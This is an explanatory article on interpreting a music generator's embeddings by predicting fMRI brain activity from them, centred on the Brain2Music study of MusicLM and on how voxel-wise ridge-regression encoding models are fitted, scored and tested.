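# Interpreting a generative model's embeddings by predicting brain activity from them

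## Embeddings, brain scans and the question that links them

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent an input, such as a music clip or a caption. Programs that generate music, images or text use embeddings throughout. Anyone with access to such a program can print the numbers, but nobody can tell what they mean by looking at them. For example, MuLan, a Google network that matches music with written descriptions, turns ten seconds of music into 128 numbers, none of which is labeled "tempo" or "sad".

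Some researchers use human brain activity to study what embeddings contain. They play music, show films or present stories to volunteers in a scanner and compute a network's embeddings of the same material. Then they test how well the embeddings predict the volunteers' brain responses, and in which parts of the brain. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, proposed this for networks that process language. They reasoned that brain recordings, unlike embeddings, have a meaningful structure because different brain regions take part in different processes.

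Denk, Takagi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to music in *Brain2Music*. They used MusicLM, a Google program that produces a recording from a text prompt, because it was the only strong music generator they had access to when they began. The journal version, *Text-to-music generation models capture musical semantic representations in the human brain*, appeared in *Nature Communications* in November 2025 (doi 10.1038/s41467-025-66731-7). Denk recalls in a blog post, also called *Brain2Music*, that the project began after Takagi and Nishimoto made news by reconstructing images from brain scans and a manager at Google asked, "Why don't we do the same for music?"

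### Scans, voxels and two kinds of model

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve cell activity indirectly, through changes in the brain's blood supply. Active neurons need more oxygen, and a few seconds later, Denk explains, slightly more blood flows to that part of the brain, which the scanner detects. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and takes one reading per voxel in each scan. In the music recordings, each voxel measures 2 mm on each side. On the *Brain2Music* web page, Denk, Takagi and colleagues describe this as many orders of magnitude larger than a neuron.

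Suppose a volunteer hears a country song and then a metal track. The signal from a voxel in the auditory cortex, the part of the brain's surface that processes sound, changes slowly, lags behind the music and is measured once every 1.5 seconds. At 120 beats a minute, three beats pass between measurements. This makes rhythm hard to recover, but perhaps not impossible. Denk and colleagues cite earlier work that combined many voxels and found information about changes 200 milliseconds apart, even with slower scans.

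*Encoding models for developmental cognitive computational neuroscience* distinguishes two kinds of model that researchers use to connect such curves to a stimulus. An encoding model predicts brain activity from features of the stimulus, and a decoding model predicts features of the stimulus from brain activity. For fifteen seconds of reggae, an encoding model might use MuLan's 128 numbers to predict the reading in one voxel. A decoding model might use the readings in several hundred voxels to predict the 128 numbers, or simply the word "reggae". In *Identifying musical pieces from fMRI data using encoding and decoding models*, Hoefle, Engel and colleagues (2018) used both kinds to work out which piece of music a person had heard.

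In a voxel-wise encoding model, every voxel gets its own regression. Denk and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and fitted tens of thousands of small models for each listener. The result is a map of where in the brain a given embedding predicts activity well and where it fails.

Decoding drew most of the press attention. Denk and colleagues predicted a MuLan embedding from a listener's brain scans and fed it to MusicLM, which generated music resembling what the listener had heard. They scored the predicted embedding by how often it correlated better with the embedding of the right clip than with those of the other clips. The preprint reports a score of 0.876 on test clips, where guessing would give 0.5. This puts the right clip around eighth out of 60. The reconstructions often had the right genre, instruments and mood, but often lost the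 order of events. *Interview with Associate Professor TAKAGI Yu published on BBC web* (2026), a notice from Takagi's university, Nagoya Institute of Technology, also describes the music as matching in basic categories such as genre and atmosphere.

A convincing reconstruction, though, is poor evidence for interpreting an embedding. MusicLM fills in whatever the embedding lacks, so the output sounds like finished music however little information came from the scan. Denk and colleagues acknowledge this. An encoding model has no generator to fill such gaps, so it directly tests whether the embedding predicts a voxel's readings for new music.

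### How MusicLM gets from a prompt to a waveform

What we can learn about MusicLM from the brain data depends on which of its parts supplied the embeddings. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023) built MusicLM from three networks that they trained separately and then froze, plus further networks that learn to generate music on top of these.

MuLan (Huang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is the part that connects music to words. It consists of two networks, called towers, that share no weights. The music tower takes in ten seconds of sound as a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has in each pitch range over time. The text tower takes in a phrase or a few sentences. Each tower outputs 128 numbers, which define an arrow in 128-dimensional space and are scaled so that its length is always 1.

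Contrastive training makes the two outputs comparable. Huang and colleagues fed the towers thousands of pairs at a time, each pair a music clip and a piece of text attached to it. Write **m**ᵢ for the music embedding of pair *i* and **w**ᵢ for its text embedding. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is for each pair

$$-\log \frac{h(\mathbf{m}_i,\mathbf{w}_i)}{\sum_{j\neq i}\big[h(\mathbf{m}_i,\mathbf{w}_j)+h(\mathbf{m}_j,\mathbf{w}_i)\big]}, \qquad h(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\exp(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}/\tau)$$

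where *h* grows as two embeddings point in more similar directions, and τ is a number, also adjusted in training, that sets how sharply it grows. The loss falls when a clip lies close to its own text, which raises the top of the fraction. It also falls when the clip lies far from other clips' texts, and its text far from other clips, which shrinks the bottom. After enough of this, a rock song lands near the words "rock music" and a long way from "calming violin solo".

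The texts came from the internet and were often only loosely about the music. Huang and colleagues collected 44 million clips, some 370,000 hours, with video titles, tags, descriptions and comments, and the names of playlists such as "Salsa for broken hearts". They filtered out much, but not all, of the text unrelated to music. Training shaped the 128 numbers to capture whatever helped the music tower match a clip with the words people put next to it. Genre, mood and instruments help a great deal. A property of the sound that people seldom write about would help less, so the embedding may capture it weakly or not at all.

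The other two frozen networks process only sound. w2v-BERT learned by filling in masked stretches of recordings. SoundStream is a codec that compresses audio into a code and can turn the code back into audio.

1. MuLan's text tower turns the prompt into 128 numbers, and MusicLM rounds these off to a code of 12 tokens, each a choice from 1,024 possible values.
2. A Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, takes those 12 tokens and produces w2v-BERT tokens one after another, 25 for each second of music. Each token stands for one of 1,024 clusters into which Agostinelli and colleagues had sorted the activations of w2v-BERT's seventh layer. These tokens keep the piece coherent over time.
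3. Further Transformers produce SoundStream tokens, 600 for each second, guided by the MuLan and w2v-BERT tokens. A coarse stage supplies the first four of twelve levels of detail and a fine stage the remaining eight.
4. SoundStream's decoder converts the tokens into a waveform.

During training, step 1 instead uses the music tower's embedding of the recording that the Transformers are learning to reproduce. This let Agostinelli and colleagues train on 280,000 hours of music without captions. At generation, the text embedding replaces the music embedding. The replacement works to the extent that the two towers produce similar embeddings for a clip and its caption, which raises the question of whether those embeddings predict activity in the same parts of the brain.

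### Which parts Denk and colleagues tested

The MusicLM "internal representations" that Denk and colleagues compare with brain activity are narrower than the phrase suggests. For the encoding models, they ran each clip the volunteers had heard through MuLan's music tower and through w2v-BERT, ran a human-written caption of the clip through MuLan's text tower, and predicted voxel activity from the resulting embeddings.

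| Embedding | Computed from | Numbers per embedding | Seconds of music covered | Embeddings per 15-second clip | Used to predict voxels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan, music tower | the clip | 128 | 10 | 4 | yes |
| MuLan, text tower | its caption | 128 | 15 | 1 | yes |
| w2v-BERT-avg | the clip | 1,024 | 5 | 7 | yes |
| SoundStream-avg | the clip | 128 | 1.5 | 10 | no, decoding only |

The suffix "-avg" means that Denk and colleagues averaged the network's activations over time to match the slow pace of fMRI. MusicLM uses 25 separate w2v-BERT tokens a second rather than this averaged form.

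Denk and colleagues did not test the hidden states of the Transformers in steps 2 and 3, that is, the activations these networks compute between input and output, even though these Transformers compose the music. Since MuLan and w2v-BERT were already frozen when the Transformers began to learn, the brain predictions would have been the same if the Transformers had never been trained. The study can therefore help us understand what information MusicLM receives about a piece of music and what kind of audio representation it passes through on the way to a waveform, but not how it chooses the next token.

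### Five listeners and 540 clips

The brain recordings are older than MusicLM. Nakai, Koide-Majima and Nishimoto (2020), in *Correspondence of categorical and feature-based representations of music in the human brain*, scanned five people aged 23 to 33 while they lay still, looked at a cross in the middle of a screen and listened to music through noise-reducing earphones. The music came from GTZAN, a standard research collection sorted by genre. The researchers took 54 pieces from each of ten genres (blues, classical, country, disco, hip-hop, jazz, metal, pop, reggae and rock) and cut a random 15 seconds from each piece, giving 540 clips.

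Each person spent about three hours in the scanner over three days. The scanner took one scan every 1.5 seconds, so each clip yielded ten scans. The volunteers heard 480 of the clips once, and the models were fitted to the resulting 4,800 scans. They heard each of the other 60 clips four times. Nakai and colleagues averaged the scans from the four repetitions to reduce noise and used these clips only for testing. They kept only voxels from the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which left between 53,421 and 64,700 voxels per person.

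Denk and colleagues reused the recordings and the split into 480 and 60 clips, and added the captions. Like Nakai and colleagues, they fitted separate models for each listener, because brains differ in anatomy and voxels do not line up across listeners.

Five people is a small sample for most psychology studies, but studies of this kind collect a lot of data from each person. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on the method, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) argue that each participant is a full replication, with their own training and test data. That is a fair answer to the worry that a result might be a fluke, but it does less to address the worry that the sample might be unusual. All five listeners had between 4 and 15 years of practice on an instrument, so the recordings cannot show whether an embedding would predict an untrained listener's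 brain activity equally well.

### Learning about the brain, learning about the network

The same regression can serve two purposes, depending on whether the researcher already understands the features or the brain activity they predict. Neuroscientists mostly use it to learn about the brain. According to Dupré la Tour and colleagues, each set of features is a hypothesis about what some part of the brain represents, and if the features predict a voxel's activity in new data, that voxel contains some of the same information. Nakai and colleagues used this approach to study how the cortex represents musical genres, comparing features whose meaning they knew, such as genre labels and measures of loudness and timbre.

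Toneva and Wehbe described earlier studies as using the alignment between networks and brains to evaluate the brain's representations, and proposed using it to evaluate the network's instead. This approach relies on existing knowledge of the brain. For example, if an embedding predicts activity in a region that other experiments have linked to melody, that is some evidence that the embedding contains information about melody. The evidence is limited by what scientists know about the region, and also by the fact that many voxels represent several kinds of features at once, as Dupré la Tour and colleagues note.

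Denk and colleagues use one set of maps to draw conclusions about both the brain and the network. MuLan's music embeddings and w2v-BERT-avg predict largely the same voxels in the auditory cortex, so the researchers infer that the auditory cortex separates simple from abstract features less sharply than the visual cortex does. MuLan's text and music embeddings also predict largely the same voxels, and the researchers infer from this that the network's two towers have learned fairly similar representations. The discussion below covers inferences about the network.

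Researchers disagree about how far such inferences reach, especially for language models, where they have used the method most. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that 22 of 25 recent studies rely on encoding models. One of the latest studies, *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026), fitted such models to the brain activity of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted activity across a wide network of brain regions in all three languages. But the variation in scores across the models' layers matched neither how well the models predict upcoming words nor how much they compress their input, two popular explanations of why language models and brains resemble each other. The study concludes that the resemblance is more robust than researchers had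 thought and "less informative about shared computational mechanisms". A network and a brain can hold some of the same information about a story or a song even if they process it quite differently.

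## Fitting and scoring a voxel-wise encoding model

To map how well a music embedding predicts brain activity, researchers cut each clip into windows, match each window with brain scans, fit a regression for every voxel, and score its predictions on music not used in the fitting. Choices at each step can raise or lower the scores even when the embedding stays the same, so interpreting the scores as evidence about a network requires knowing how they were produced.

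### Cutting clips into windows

Denk and colleagues computed each embedding from a window of fixed length, moved the window forward by 1.5 seconds, the interval between scans, and computed the next one. If every window has to fit inside the 15-second clip, a window of *w* seconds fits

$$\left\lfloor \frac{15-w}{1.5} \right\rfloor + 1$$

times, where the brackets mean rounding down. MuLan's music tower needs ten seconds, so its windows start at 0, 1.5, 3 and 4.5 seconds, and a fifth would run past the end of the clip. Each window, together with the brain reading that goes with it, makes one pair for the regression.

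| Embedding | Window length | Windows start at | Windows per clip | Overlap between neighbors | Pairs from 480 training clips | Pairs from 60 test clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuLan, music tower | 10 s | 0 to 4.5 s | 4 | 8.5 s | 1,920 | 240 |
| w2v-BERT-avg | 5 s | 0 to 9 s | 7 | 3.5 s | 3,360 | 420 |
| SoundStream-avg | 1.5 s | 0 to 13.5 s | 10 | none | 4,800 | 600 |

MuLan gives one embedding per window, but w2v-BERT produces 25 sets of activations per second and SoundStream produces 50. The suffix "-avg" means that the sets in each window are averaged into one, 125 sets for w2v-BERT and 75 for SoundStream. This averaging discards the order of the activations.

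Some condensing is unavoidable, and averaging is a reasonable way to do it. Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova (2025) compared several methods on brain recordings of people listening to stories, using *LITcoder*, their software library for encoding models. With the language model GPT-2 small, averaging the activations for all the words in a scan gave better predictions than keeping only the last word's. But their windows lasted 1.5 or 2 seconds, so the result may not hold for five-second windows of music, which leave more time for the sound to change.

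A caption or genre label describes the whole clip, so it yields only one vector. Denk and colleagues up-sampled these vectors to MuLan's rate, which in effect repeats the same vector for all four windows. A model built on captions or genres can therefore predict differences between clips but not changes within one.

### Matching windows with scans

The standard way to handle the lag in the blood response is to give the regression several delayed copies of the features. In an example from Dupré la Tour and colleagues' tutorial, the scanner takes one scan every two seconds. The regression predicts the reading at second 30 from the features at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30, with a separate weight for each feature at each delay. Researchers therefore don't have to assume the length of the lag in advance, and it can differ between voxels.

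Nakai and colleagues, who made the music recordings, used five delays from 1.5 to 7.5 seconds, which turned their ten genre labels into 50 features. Binhuraib and colleagues list four well-known language studies, which used zero, four, six and eight delays. In their own tests, adding delays improved predictions until the longest delay was about 9 to 12 seconds in two datasets and somewhat less in a third. Beyond that, scores leveled off or fell.

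Denk and colleagues averaged the scans within each window instead of copying features. For the MuLan window from 0 to 10 seconds, they describe averaging "five fMRI scans" that cover 0 to 10.5 seconds, but at 1.5 seconds per scan, that span holds seven. The error appears in both the preprint and the journal version and is probably only a slip in the description.

The treatment of the blood delay matters more. Neither version of the paper mentions shifting the scans to allow for the delay, and the regression had no delayed copies of the embedding from which to learn it. In the journal version, the MuLan model of Denk and colleagues has 128 weights per voxel, one for each number in the embedding. With the five delays that Nakai and colleagues used, it would have 640. Denk and colleagues may have shifted the scans without reporting it, which their public analysis code might show. But by their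 description, they paired each window of music with scans taken while it played.

If so, many of the scans came too early. Nakai and colleagues played 40 clips of 15 seconds in each ten-minute run, which leaves no pause between clips. The first scans of each clip would still include the response to the previous one. Since the clips came in random order, this leftover response acts mostly as noise. It should lower the scores, and it is unlikely to create a good score where the embedding contains nothing relevant.

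The loss would differ between embeddings, though. A ten-second MuLan window is long enough for much of the response to arrive before the window ends. A five-second w2v-BERT window leaves little time for this, and a 1.5-second SoundStream window almost none. Repetition in music reduces the problem, since a reggae clip, for example, sounds much the same at second 3 as at second 8. Still, a difference in scores between two embeddings may partly reflect their window lengths. Denk and colleagues list imperfect alignment as one possible reason why w2v-BERT and SoundStream did worse than MuLan in decoding.

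*Retrieval-Based Brain Decoding by Alignment, not Complexity* (2026), which reuses the same recordings, applies a simple correction. For each clip, the researchers discarded the first three scans (4.5 seconds) and averaged the next ten. This gives one brain reading per clip, with 480 pairs for training and 60 for testing. Averaging removes information about change within a clip, but each reading mostly reflects the music it is paired with.

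### Fitting the weights

The embeddings form a table *X* with one row per window and one column per number in the embedding. For MuLan, *X* has 1,920 rows and 128 columns. The list *y* holds one voxel's 1,920 readings, and *b* holds the 128 weights that the regression estimates. The predictions are *Xb*, where each prediction is the sum of the numbers in one row, each multiplied by its weight.

Before this step, Denk and colleagues corrected the scans for head movement, removed slow drift and rescaled each voxel's readings to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A positive reading therefore means the signal is above that voxel's average.

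Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimize the squared error. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* (Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, 2022) explains why this often fails with embeddings. When two features rise and fall together, the data barely determine how to divide the weight between them, so a little noise can give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight. When there are more features than independent samples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them predict new data badly.

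Ridge regression adds a charge for large weights. It chooses *b* to minimize

$$\lVert Xb-y\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert b\rVert^2$$

where the double bars with the small 2 stand for a sum of squares. The first term is the total squared error, the second is the sum of the squared weights, and the number α sets how heavily large weights count. The solution has an exact formula,

$$b=(X^{\top}X+\alpha I)^{-1}X^{\top}y,$$

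in which *X*ᵀ is *X* with rows and columns swapped and *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

A case with one feature and three windows is small enough to work by hand. Let the feature be *x* = (−1, 0, 1) and the voxel's readings *y* = (−2, 0, 2). Then *X*ᵀ*X* is (−1)² + 0² + 1² = 2, and *X*ᵀ*y* is (−1)(−2) + 0 + (1)(2) = 4. The formula becomes

$$b=\frac{4}{2+\alpha}.$$

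With no penalty, the weight is 2 and the predictions match the readings exactly. With α = 2, the weight falls to 1 and the predictions are (−1, 0, 1). This weight gives the smallest total of squared error and penalty, which is 2 + 2 = 4. A weight of 2 has no error but a penalty of 2 × 2² = 8, and a weight of 0 has no penalty but a squared error of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8.

The smaller weight fits these three readings worse, but it predicts responses to new music better if noise exaggerated the readings and the voxel actually responds half as strongly. Nobody can tell from the training data whether this is the case, so α has to be tested on data that the regression did not use.

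With 128 features, the penalty shrinks some combinations of features much more than others. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares weight along each eigenvector of *X*ᵀ*X* by σ/(σ + α), where the eigenvalue σ measures how much the embeddings vary in that direction. With α = 2, a direction with σ = 200 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with σ = 0.1 keeps about 5%. The regression therefore relies mostly on properties that make the embeddings of different clips very different. Suppose MuLan encoded the key of a piece, but only in tiny differences between embeddings. The penalty would suppress most of that information, even if some voxels tracked key closely. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an embedding lacks a given kind of information.

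### Choosing the penalty

Denk and colleagues chose α by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training data into five parts, fitted the regression on four and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had scored it on every part. They then chose the α with the best scores. According to Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues, researchers usually try values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and then refit the model on all the training data with the best value.

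Denk and colleagues used a separate α for each quantity they predicted. For decoding, this meant 128 values, one for each number in a MuLan embedding. In encoding, the same rule gives each voxel its own α, which makes sense because some voxels are noisier than others. Nakai and colleagues had used a slightly different scheme on the same scans, in which they split the training data at random ten times, each time using 80% for fitting and 20% for checking.

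The part of the formula in front of *y* depends on the music and on α, but not on the voxel, so a computer can calculate it once for each α and reuse it for all of a listener's roughly 60,000 regressions. This is one reason ridge regression is popular for brain maps. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues note that the main alternatives, such as the lasso, have no comparable shortcut, so they need more computation with each additional voxel.

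Even a well-chosen penalty leaves some overfitting. When Denk and colleagues predicted MuLan embeddings from brain scans, the predictions correlated with the true embeddings at 0.538 on the training clips but only 0.307 on the test clips. Those figures come from decoding, where several hundred voxels may serve as features, but encoding models also overfit. A training score partly reflects noise that the regression has fit, so encoding models should be judged only by their scores on test data.

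### Keeping whole clips out of the training data

The 1,920 MuLan pairs contain much less information than 1,920 separate measurements would. Neighboring windows share 8.5 of their ten seconds, and even the first and last windows of a clip share 5.5 seconds. Similarly, neighboring averaged brain readings share six of their seven scans. Even without this overlap, the slow blood response would make successive scans resemble each other. The number of independent samples is somewhere between 480, the number of clips, and 1,920, and is probably much nearer to 480.

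If a researcher shuffled all the pairs and set some aside at random, nearly every test window would closely match a training window in both its embedding and its brain reading. The regression could then score well by fitting individual clips, without learning anything that carries over to other music. This problem has affected studies of language, and Binhuraib and colleagues found much higher scores with shuffled splits than with unbroken stretches of time.

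The final test on the music recordings avoids the problem because its 60 clips never occur in the training data. Nakai and colleagues also played these clips in separate runs. If a training clip had come directly before a test clip, some of the response to the training clip would have leaked into the test clip's scans.

The choice of α is less clear. Neither version of the MusicLM study states whether windows from the same clip stayed together in the five-part split used for cross-validation. If they did not, cross-validation would have rewarded memorizing clips and favored too small a penalty. This could have made the final scores somewhat worse but could not have inflated them, because the test clips remained unseen.

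### Scoring predictions on new music

Once the weights are fixed, the model predicts each voxel's readings for the 60 test clips. Denk and colleagues scored these predictions with Pearson's correlation coefficient,

$$r=\frac{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)(\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t(\hat y_t-\bar{\hat y})^2}},$$

where *y* stands for the measured readings, *ŷ* for the predicted ones, and a bar for an average. The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the readings, around 0 if the two have nothing to do with each other, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

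The other common score is *R*², the share of variance explained:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2}{\lVert y-\bar y\rVert^2}.$$

Correlation and *R*² can disagree. In the example with three readings, the weight of 1 gives predictions of (−1, 0, 1) for readings of (−2, 0, 2). The correlation is 1 because the pattern is right, but *R*² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 because the predictions are too small. Correlation ignores errors of scale, so it suits the question of whether an embedding contains the right information. *R*² can also fall below zero, when the predictions are worse than guessing the voxel's average every time.

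Since the four windows of a clip are similar, the correlation mostly reflects how well the model predicts differences between clips. For example, a voxel might respond more strongly to clips with singing than to instrumental ones. An embedding that separates the two would score well on that voxel, even if it contained no information about when the singer enters.

### Separating predictions from luck

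Among 60,000 voxels, some will correlate with any set of predictions by chance. A significance test estimates how large these chance correlations could be. Denk and colleagues changed their test between the two versions of their study.

The 2023 preprint compared each voxel's score with correlations between pairs of random lists, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution and as long as the test data. This treats the test pairs as independent measurements, which they are not. With 240 independent pairs, a correlation above about 0.11 arises by chance in one voxel out of 20. If the 240 pairs carry only as much information as 60 independent ones, one for each clip, the threshold rises to about 0.21, and a voxel with a score of 0.15 would no longer pass.

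For the 2025 paper, Denk and colleagues shuffled a voxel's measured readings, correlated the shuffled readings with the predictions, and repeated this 10,000 times. The voxel counts as significant if its real score clearly exceeds the shuffled ones. The advantage of this permutation test is that it compares each voxel with its own shuffled readings, which keep any extreme values that a bell curve would not produce.

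Whether the new test also accounts for overlapping windows depends on what Denk and colleagues shuffled. Shuffling individual readings breaks up the runs of similar values and gives almost the same threshold as the Gaussian lists. Shuffling whole clips, with their four readings together, preserves the runs and gives a stricter and fairer threshold. They call the test "blockwise" in their results, which suggests that they shuffled whole clips, but their description of the procedure mentions only shuffling the time course and gives no block length.

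This hardly matters for the main findings. The color scale of their maps runs up to a correlation of 0.8, and scores near that in the auditory cortex would pass either test. It matters more for the "modest number" of significant voxels they report in other parts of the cortex, including the lateral prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead. If scores there are only slightly above the threshold, many of these voxels might no longer count as significant under a stricter test.

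Both versions also correct for the number of voxels. Without a correction, about 3,000 of 60,000 voxels would pass a 5% threshold even if the embedding predicted nothing. Denk and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the voxels that pass. The usual procedure, which Nakai and colleagues used on these recordings, ranks the voxels by *p*-value, the probability that chance would give a score at least as high. With 60,000 voxels, the threshold for the *k*-th smallest *p*-value is 0.05 × *k*/60,000. A *p*-value of 0.0001, the smallest above zero that 10,000 shuffles can give, therefore passes if at least 120 voxels have *p*-values that low.

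A model's predictions for a voxel can be statistically significant but still inaccurate. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues warn that any effect, however small, becomes significant with enough data, and they recommend always reporting the effect size as well. A correlation of 0.2 can be statistically significant and still leave 96% of the variance in a voxel's readings unexplained.

### Allowing for noise in the scans

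Every reading includes some noise from the scanner, the listener's breathing and heartbeat, or stray thoughts. No description of the music could predict this noise, so it accounts for part of the unexplained 96%. The noise ceiling is the score a perfect model could reach despite it.

Researchers estimate the ceiling by playing the same thing several times. Whatever stays the same from one repetition to the next counts as signal, and whatever changes counts as noise. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026), a study of people watching short videos, gives the formula for readings averaged over *n* repetitions:

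$$NC=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}/n}$$

where σ² stands for variance. Take a voxel whose noise variance is four times its signal variance. With a single presentation, the ceiling is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so a perfect model could explain only a fifth of the variance. Averaging four presentations raises the ceiling to 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. With ten, the number in the video study, it reaches 0.71.

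A researcher can then divide the score by the ceiling. Suppose an embedding predicts this voxel with a correlation of 0.5 after four presentations. The predictions then explain 0.5², or 0.25, of the variance. Since the ceiling is 0.5, that is half of what any model could have explained. To correct the correlation itself, the researcher divides it by the square root of the ceiling, which gives 0.5/0.71, or about 0.7.

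The volunteers heard each test clip four times, so a noise ceiling can be calculated from the music recordings. But neither the preprint nor the main text of the 2025 paper reports one, and the scores in both are raw correlations.

This matters little when Denk and colleagues compare two embeddings in the same voxel, because the same ceiling applies to both. Comparisons between regions are harder to interpret. If MuLan predicts activity in the auditory cortex well and in the prefrontal cortex badly, the prefrontal cortex may represent something that MuLan lacks, or its readings may vary more from one hearing to the next. Comparisons between listeners have a similar problem. In all three story-listening datasets that Binhuraib and colleagues examined, people who moved their heads more in the scanner had lower prediction scores.

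Estimating a ceiling for these recordings would need some care. The calculation assumes that the brain responds the same way each time a clip is played, but a listener may well respond differently to a disco track on the fourth hearing. Nakai and colleagues also repeated each set of ten test clips in the same order, so any leftover response from the preceding clip would recur with nearly every repetition and count as signal. An embedding of the current clip could not predict that response, so the estimated ceiling might be too high for any embedding to reach.

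### Would a nonlinear model predict better?

Ridge regression can only add up weighted features. For example, if a voxel responds to loud singing but not to loudness or singing alone, ridge regression can learn this only if the embedding already has a feature for the combination. A more flexible model could learn it without one.

Denk and colleagues tested two such models on voxels in the primary auditory cortex, the first part of the cortex to process sound. One was a perceptron, a simple neural network, which passed the MuLan embedding through two layers of 512 units. The other was a small Transformer with two layers. They trained both on the same clips as the ridge regression and, to limit overfitting, stopped after five rounds without improvement on validation data.

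Neither network beat ridge regression in any of the five listeners. For the perceptron, the corrected *p*-values for the difference were 0.81 in one listener and 1.0 in the other four. For the Transformer, they ranged from 0.06 to 1.0. Denk and colleagues take this to suggest that what MuLan embeddings can explain in this region is "largely linear".

The result justifies using ridge regression here, because two standard alternatives did no better on these recordings and ridge regression is faster and easier to interpret. The result is weaker evidence about how the brain and the embedding relate. The perceptron had to learn about 330,000 parameters before its final layer from only 480 clips, so it could easily have missed a nonlinear relationship. The Transformer may not have been a much better test. Transformers are good at relating the items of a sequence to each other, but Denk and colleagues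 describe feeding theirs one embedding at a time. They also did not report such a test for w2v-BERT-avg, or for regions beyond the primary auditory cortex, where the relationship could be more complicated.

Another reason to prefer a linear model, even where a flexible one predicts better, is that its success depends on what the embedding makes explicit. Dupré la Tour, Eickenberg and colleagues point out that an image's pixels contain all the information about what it shows, but not explicitly, because getting from pixels to "dog" takes a lot of computation. A powerful enough model could do that computation itself and predict a voxel that responds to dogs from pixels alone. Similarly, MuLan computes its embedding from the sound of the music, so the sound contains all the information in the embedding. A regression that could do the same computation would predict brain activity from the raw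 recording, and its success would reveal nothing about MuLan. A linear regression cannot do this, so when it predicts a voxel well, the embedding must already hold the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can use.

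## Comparing two audio embeddings inside a music generator

MuLan's training on text should make its music embedding more abstract than the activations of w2v-BERT, which learned from sound alone. Denk and colleagues treat MuLan as the high-level embedding and w2v-BERT-avg as the low-level one, and test whether the two predict activity in different parts of the brain.

Early areas of the visual cortex respond to simple features such as edges, and later areas respond to objects. When researchers predict this activity from an image-recognition network, shallow layers tend to do best in the early areas and deep layers in the later ones. If the auditory cortex has a similar hierarchy, w2v-BERT-avg should predict activity better in the primary auditory cortex, and MuLan should do better in the regions around it.

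### Largely the same voxels

Denk and colleagues found no such split. Both embeddings predicted activity in the auditory cortex, and their maps look much alike. They also plotted each voxel's prediction score from MuLan against its score from w2v-BERT-avg. When one embedding predicted a voxel well, the other usually did too. They conclude that the hierarchy in the auditory cortex is "not as pronounced as previously thought".

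However, two maps can look alike even when the embeddings have opposite strengths, because every score also depends on how noisy the voxel is. Take two imaginary voxels, one with clean readings and one with noisy readings:

| | Clean voxel | Noisy voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Noise ceiling (share of variance any model could explain) | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Part of that share explained by embedding 1 | 80% | 40% |
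| Part of that share explained by embedding 2 | 40% | 80% |
| Correlation score of embedding 1 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Correlation score of embedding 2 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

In both maps, the clean voxel would look bright and the noisy one dim, even though each embedding explains twice as much as the other in one of the two voxels. To find a hierarchy, researchers need to look at the difference between the two scores and where on the cortex it changes sign. Denk and colleagues plot how large the differences are but not where they occur, and the main text includes no map of them.

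Two embeddings can also score equally in a voxel without holding the same information. Suppose a voxel responds to singing and to heavy bass. One embedding could predict the part of the response due to singing, the other the part due to bass, and both could score 0.5. A joint regression on both embeddings would reveal this, because removing either one would lower the score. Denk and colleagues fitted a joint model for MuLan's music and text embeddings, but don't describe one for MuLan and w2v-BERT-avg.

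Denk and colleagues did report one difference between the two embeddings in the 2023 preprint. MuLan tended to score higher than w2v-BERT-avg in the lateral prefrontal cortex, outside the auditory cortex, and they took this as a sign that MuLan captures high-level information about music. They dropped the claim from the 2025 paper without explaining why. They had replaced their significance test by then, so the advantage may not have been significant under the new one. Whatever the reason, the result should no longer count as evidence that MuLan is the more abstract embedding.

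### Studies that found a gradient

The idea of an auditory hierarchy rests partly on earlier comparisons between neural networks and brains. In *A Task-Optimized Neural Network Replicates Human Auditory Behavior, Predicts Brain Responses* (2018), Kell, Yamins and colleagues trained a network to recognize words and musical genres in two-second clips with background noise, then used its layers to predict how eight people's brains had responded to 165 everyday sounds. Intermediate layers best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, and deeper layers those in the areas around it.

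Kell and colleagues also mapped the difference, which the MusicLM study did not do. For each voxel, they subtracted the variance explained by an intermediate layer from the variance explained by a deeper one. The resulting gradient appeared in individual listeners and remained when the researchers excluded all speech and music, leaving 113 sounds. It did not appear when they used a network with the same design but random weights. The gradient therefore depends on what the network learned, not only on deeper layers covering longer stretches of sound.

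A result from one network might not hold for others. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 19 networks, ten built by the team and nine by others. It used the same eight listeners and a second group of 20. Fifteen networks predicted responses in the auditory cortex better than a standard model made of hand-designed sound filters. Across these fifteen, earlier stages best predicted responses in the primary auditory cortex, while later stages best predicted those in the areas in front of, beside and behind it. Shuffling the weights inside each stage removed this pattern.

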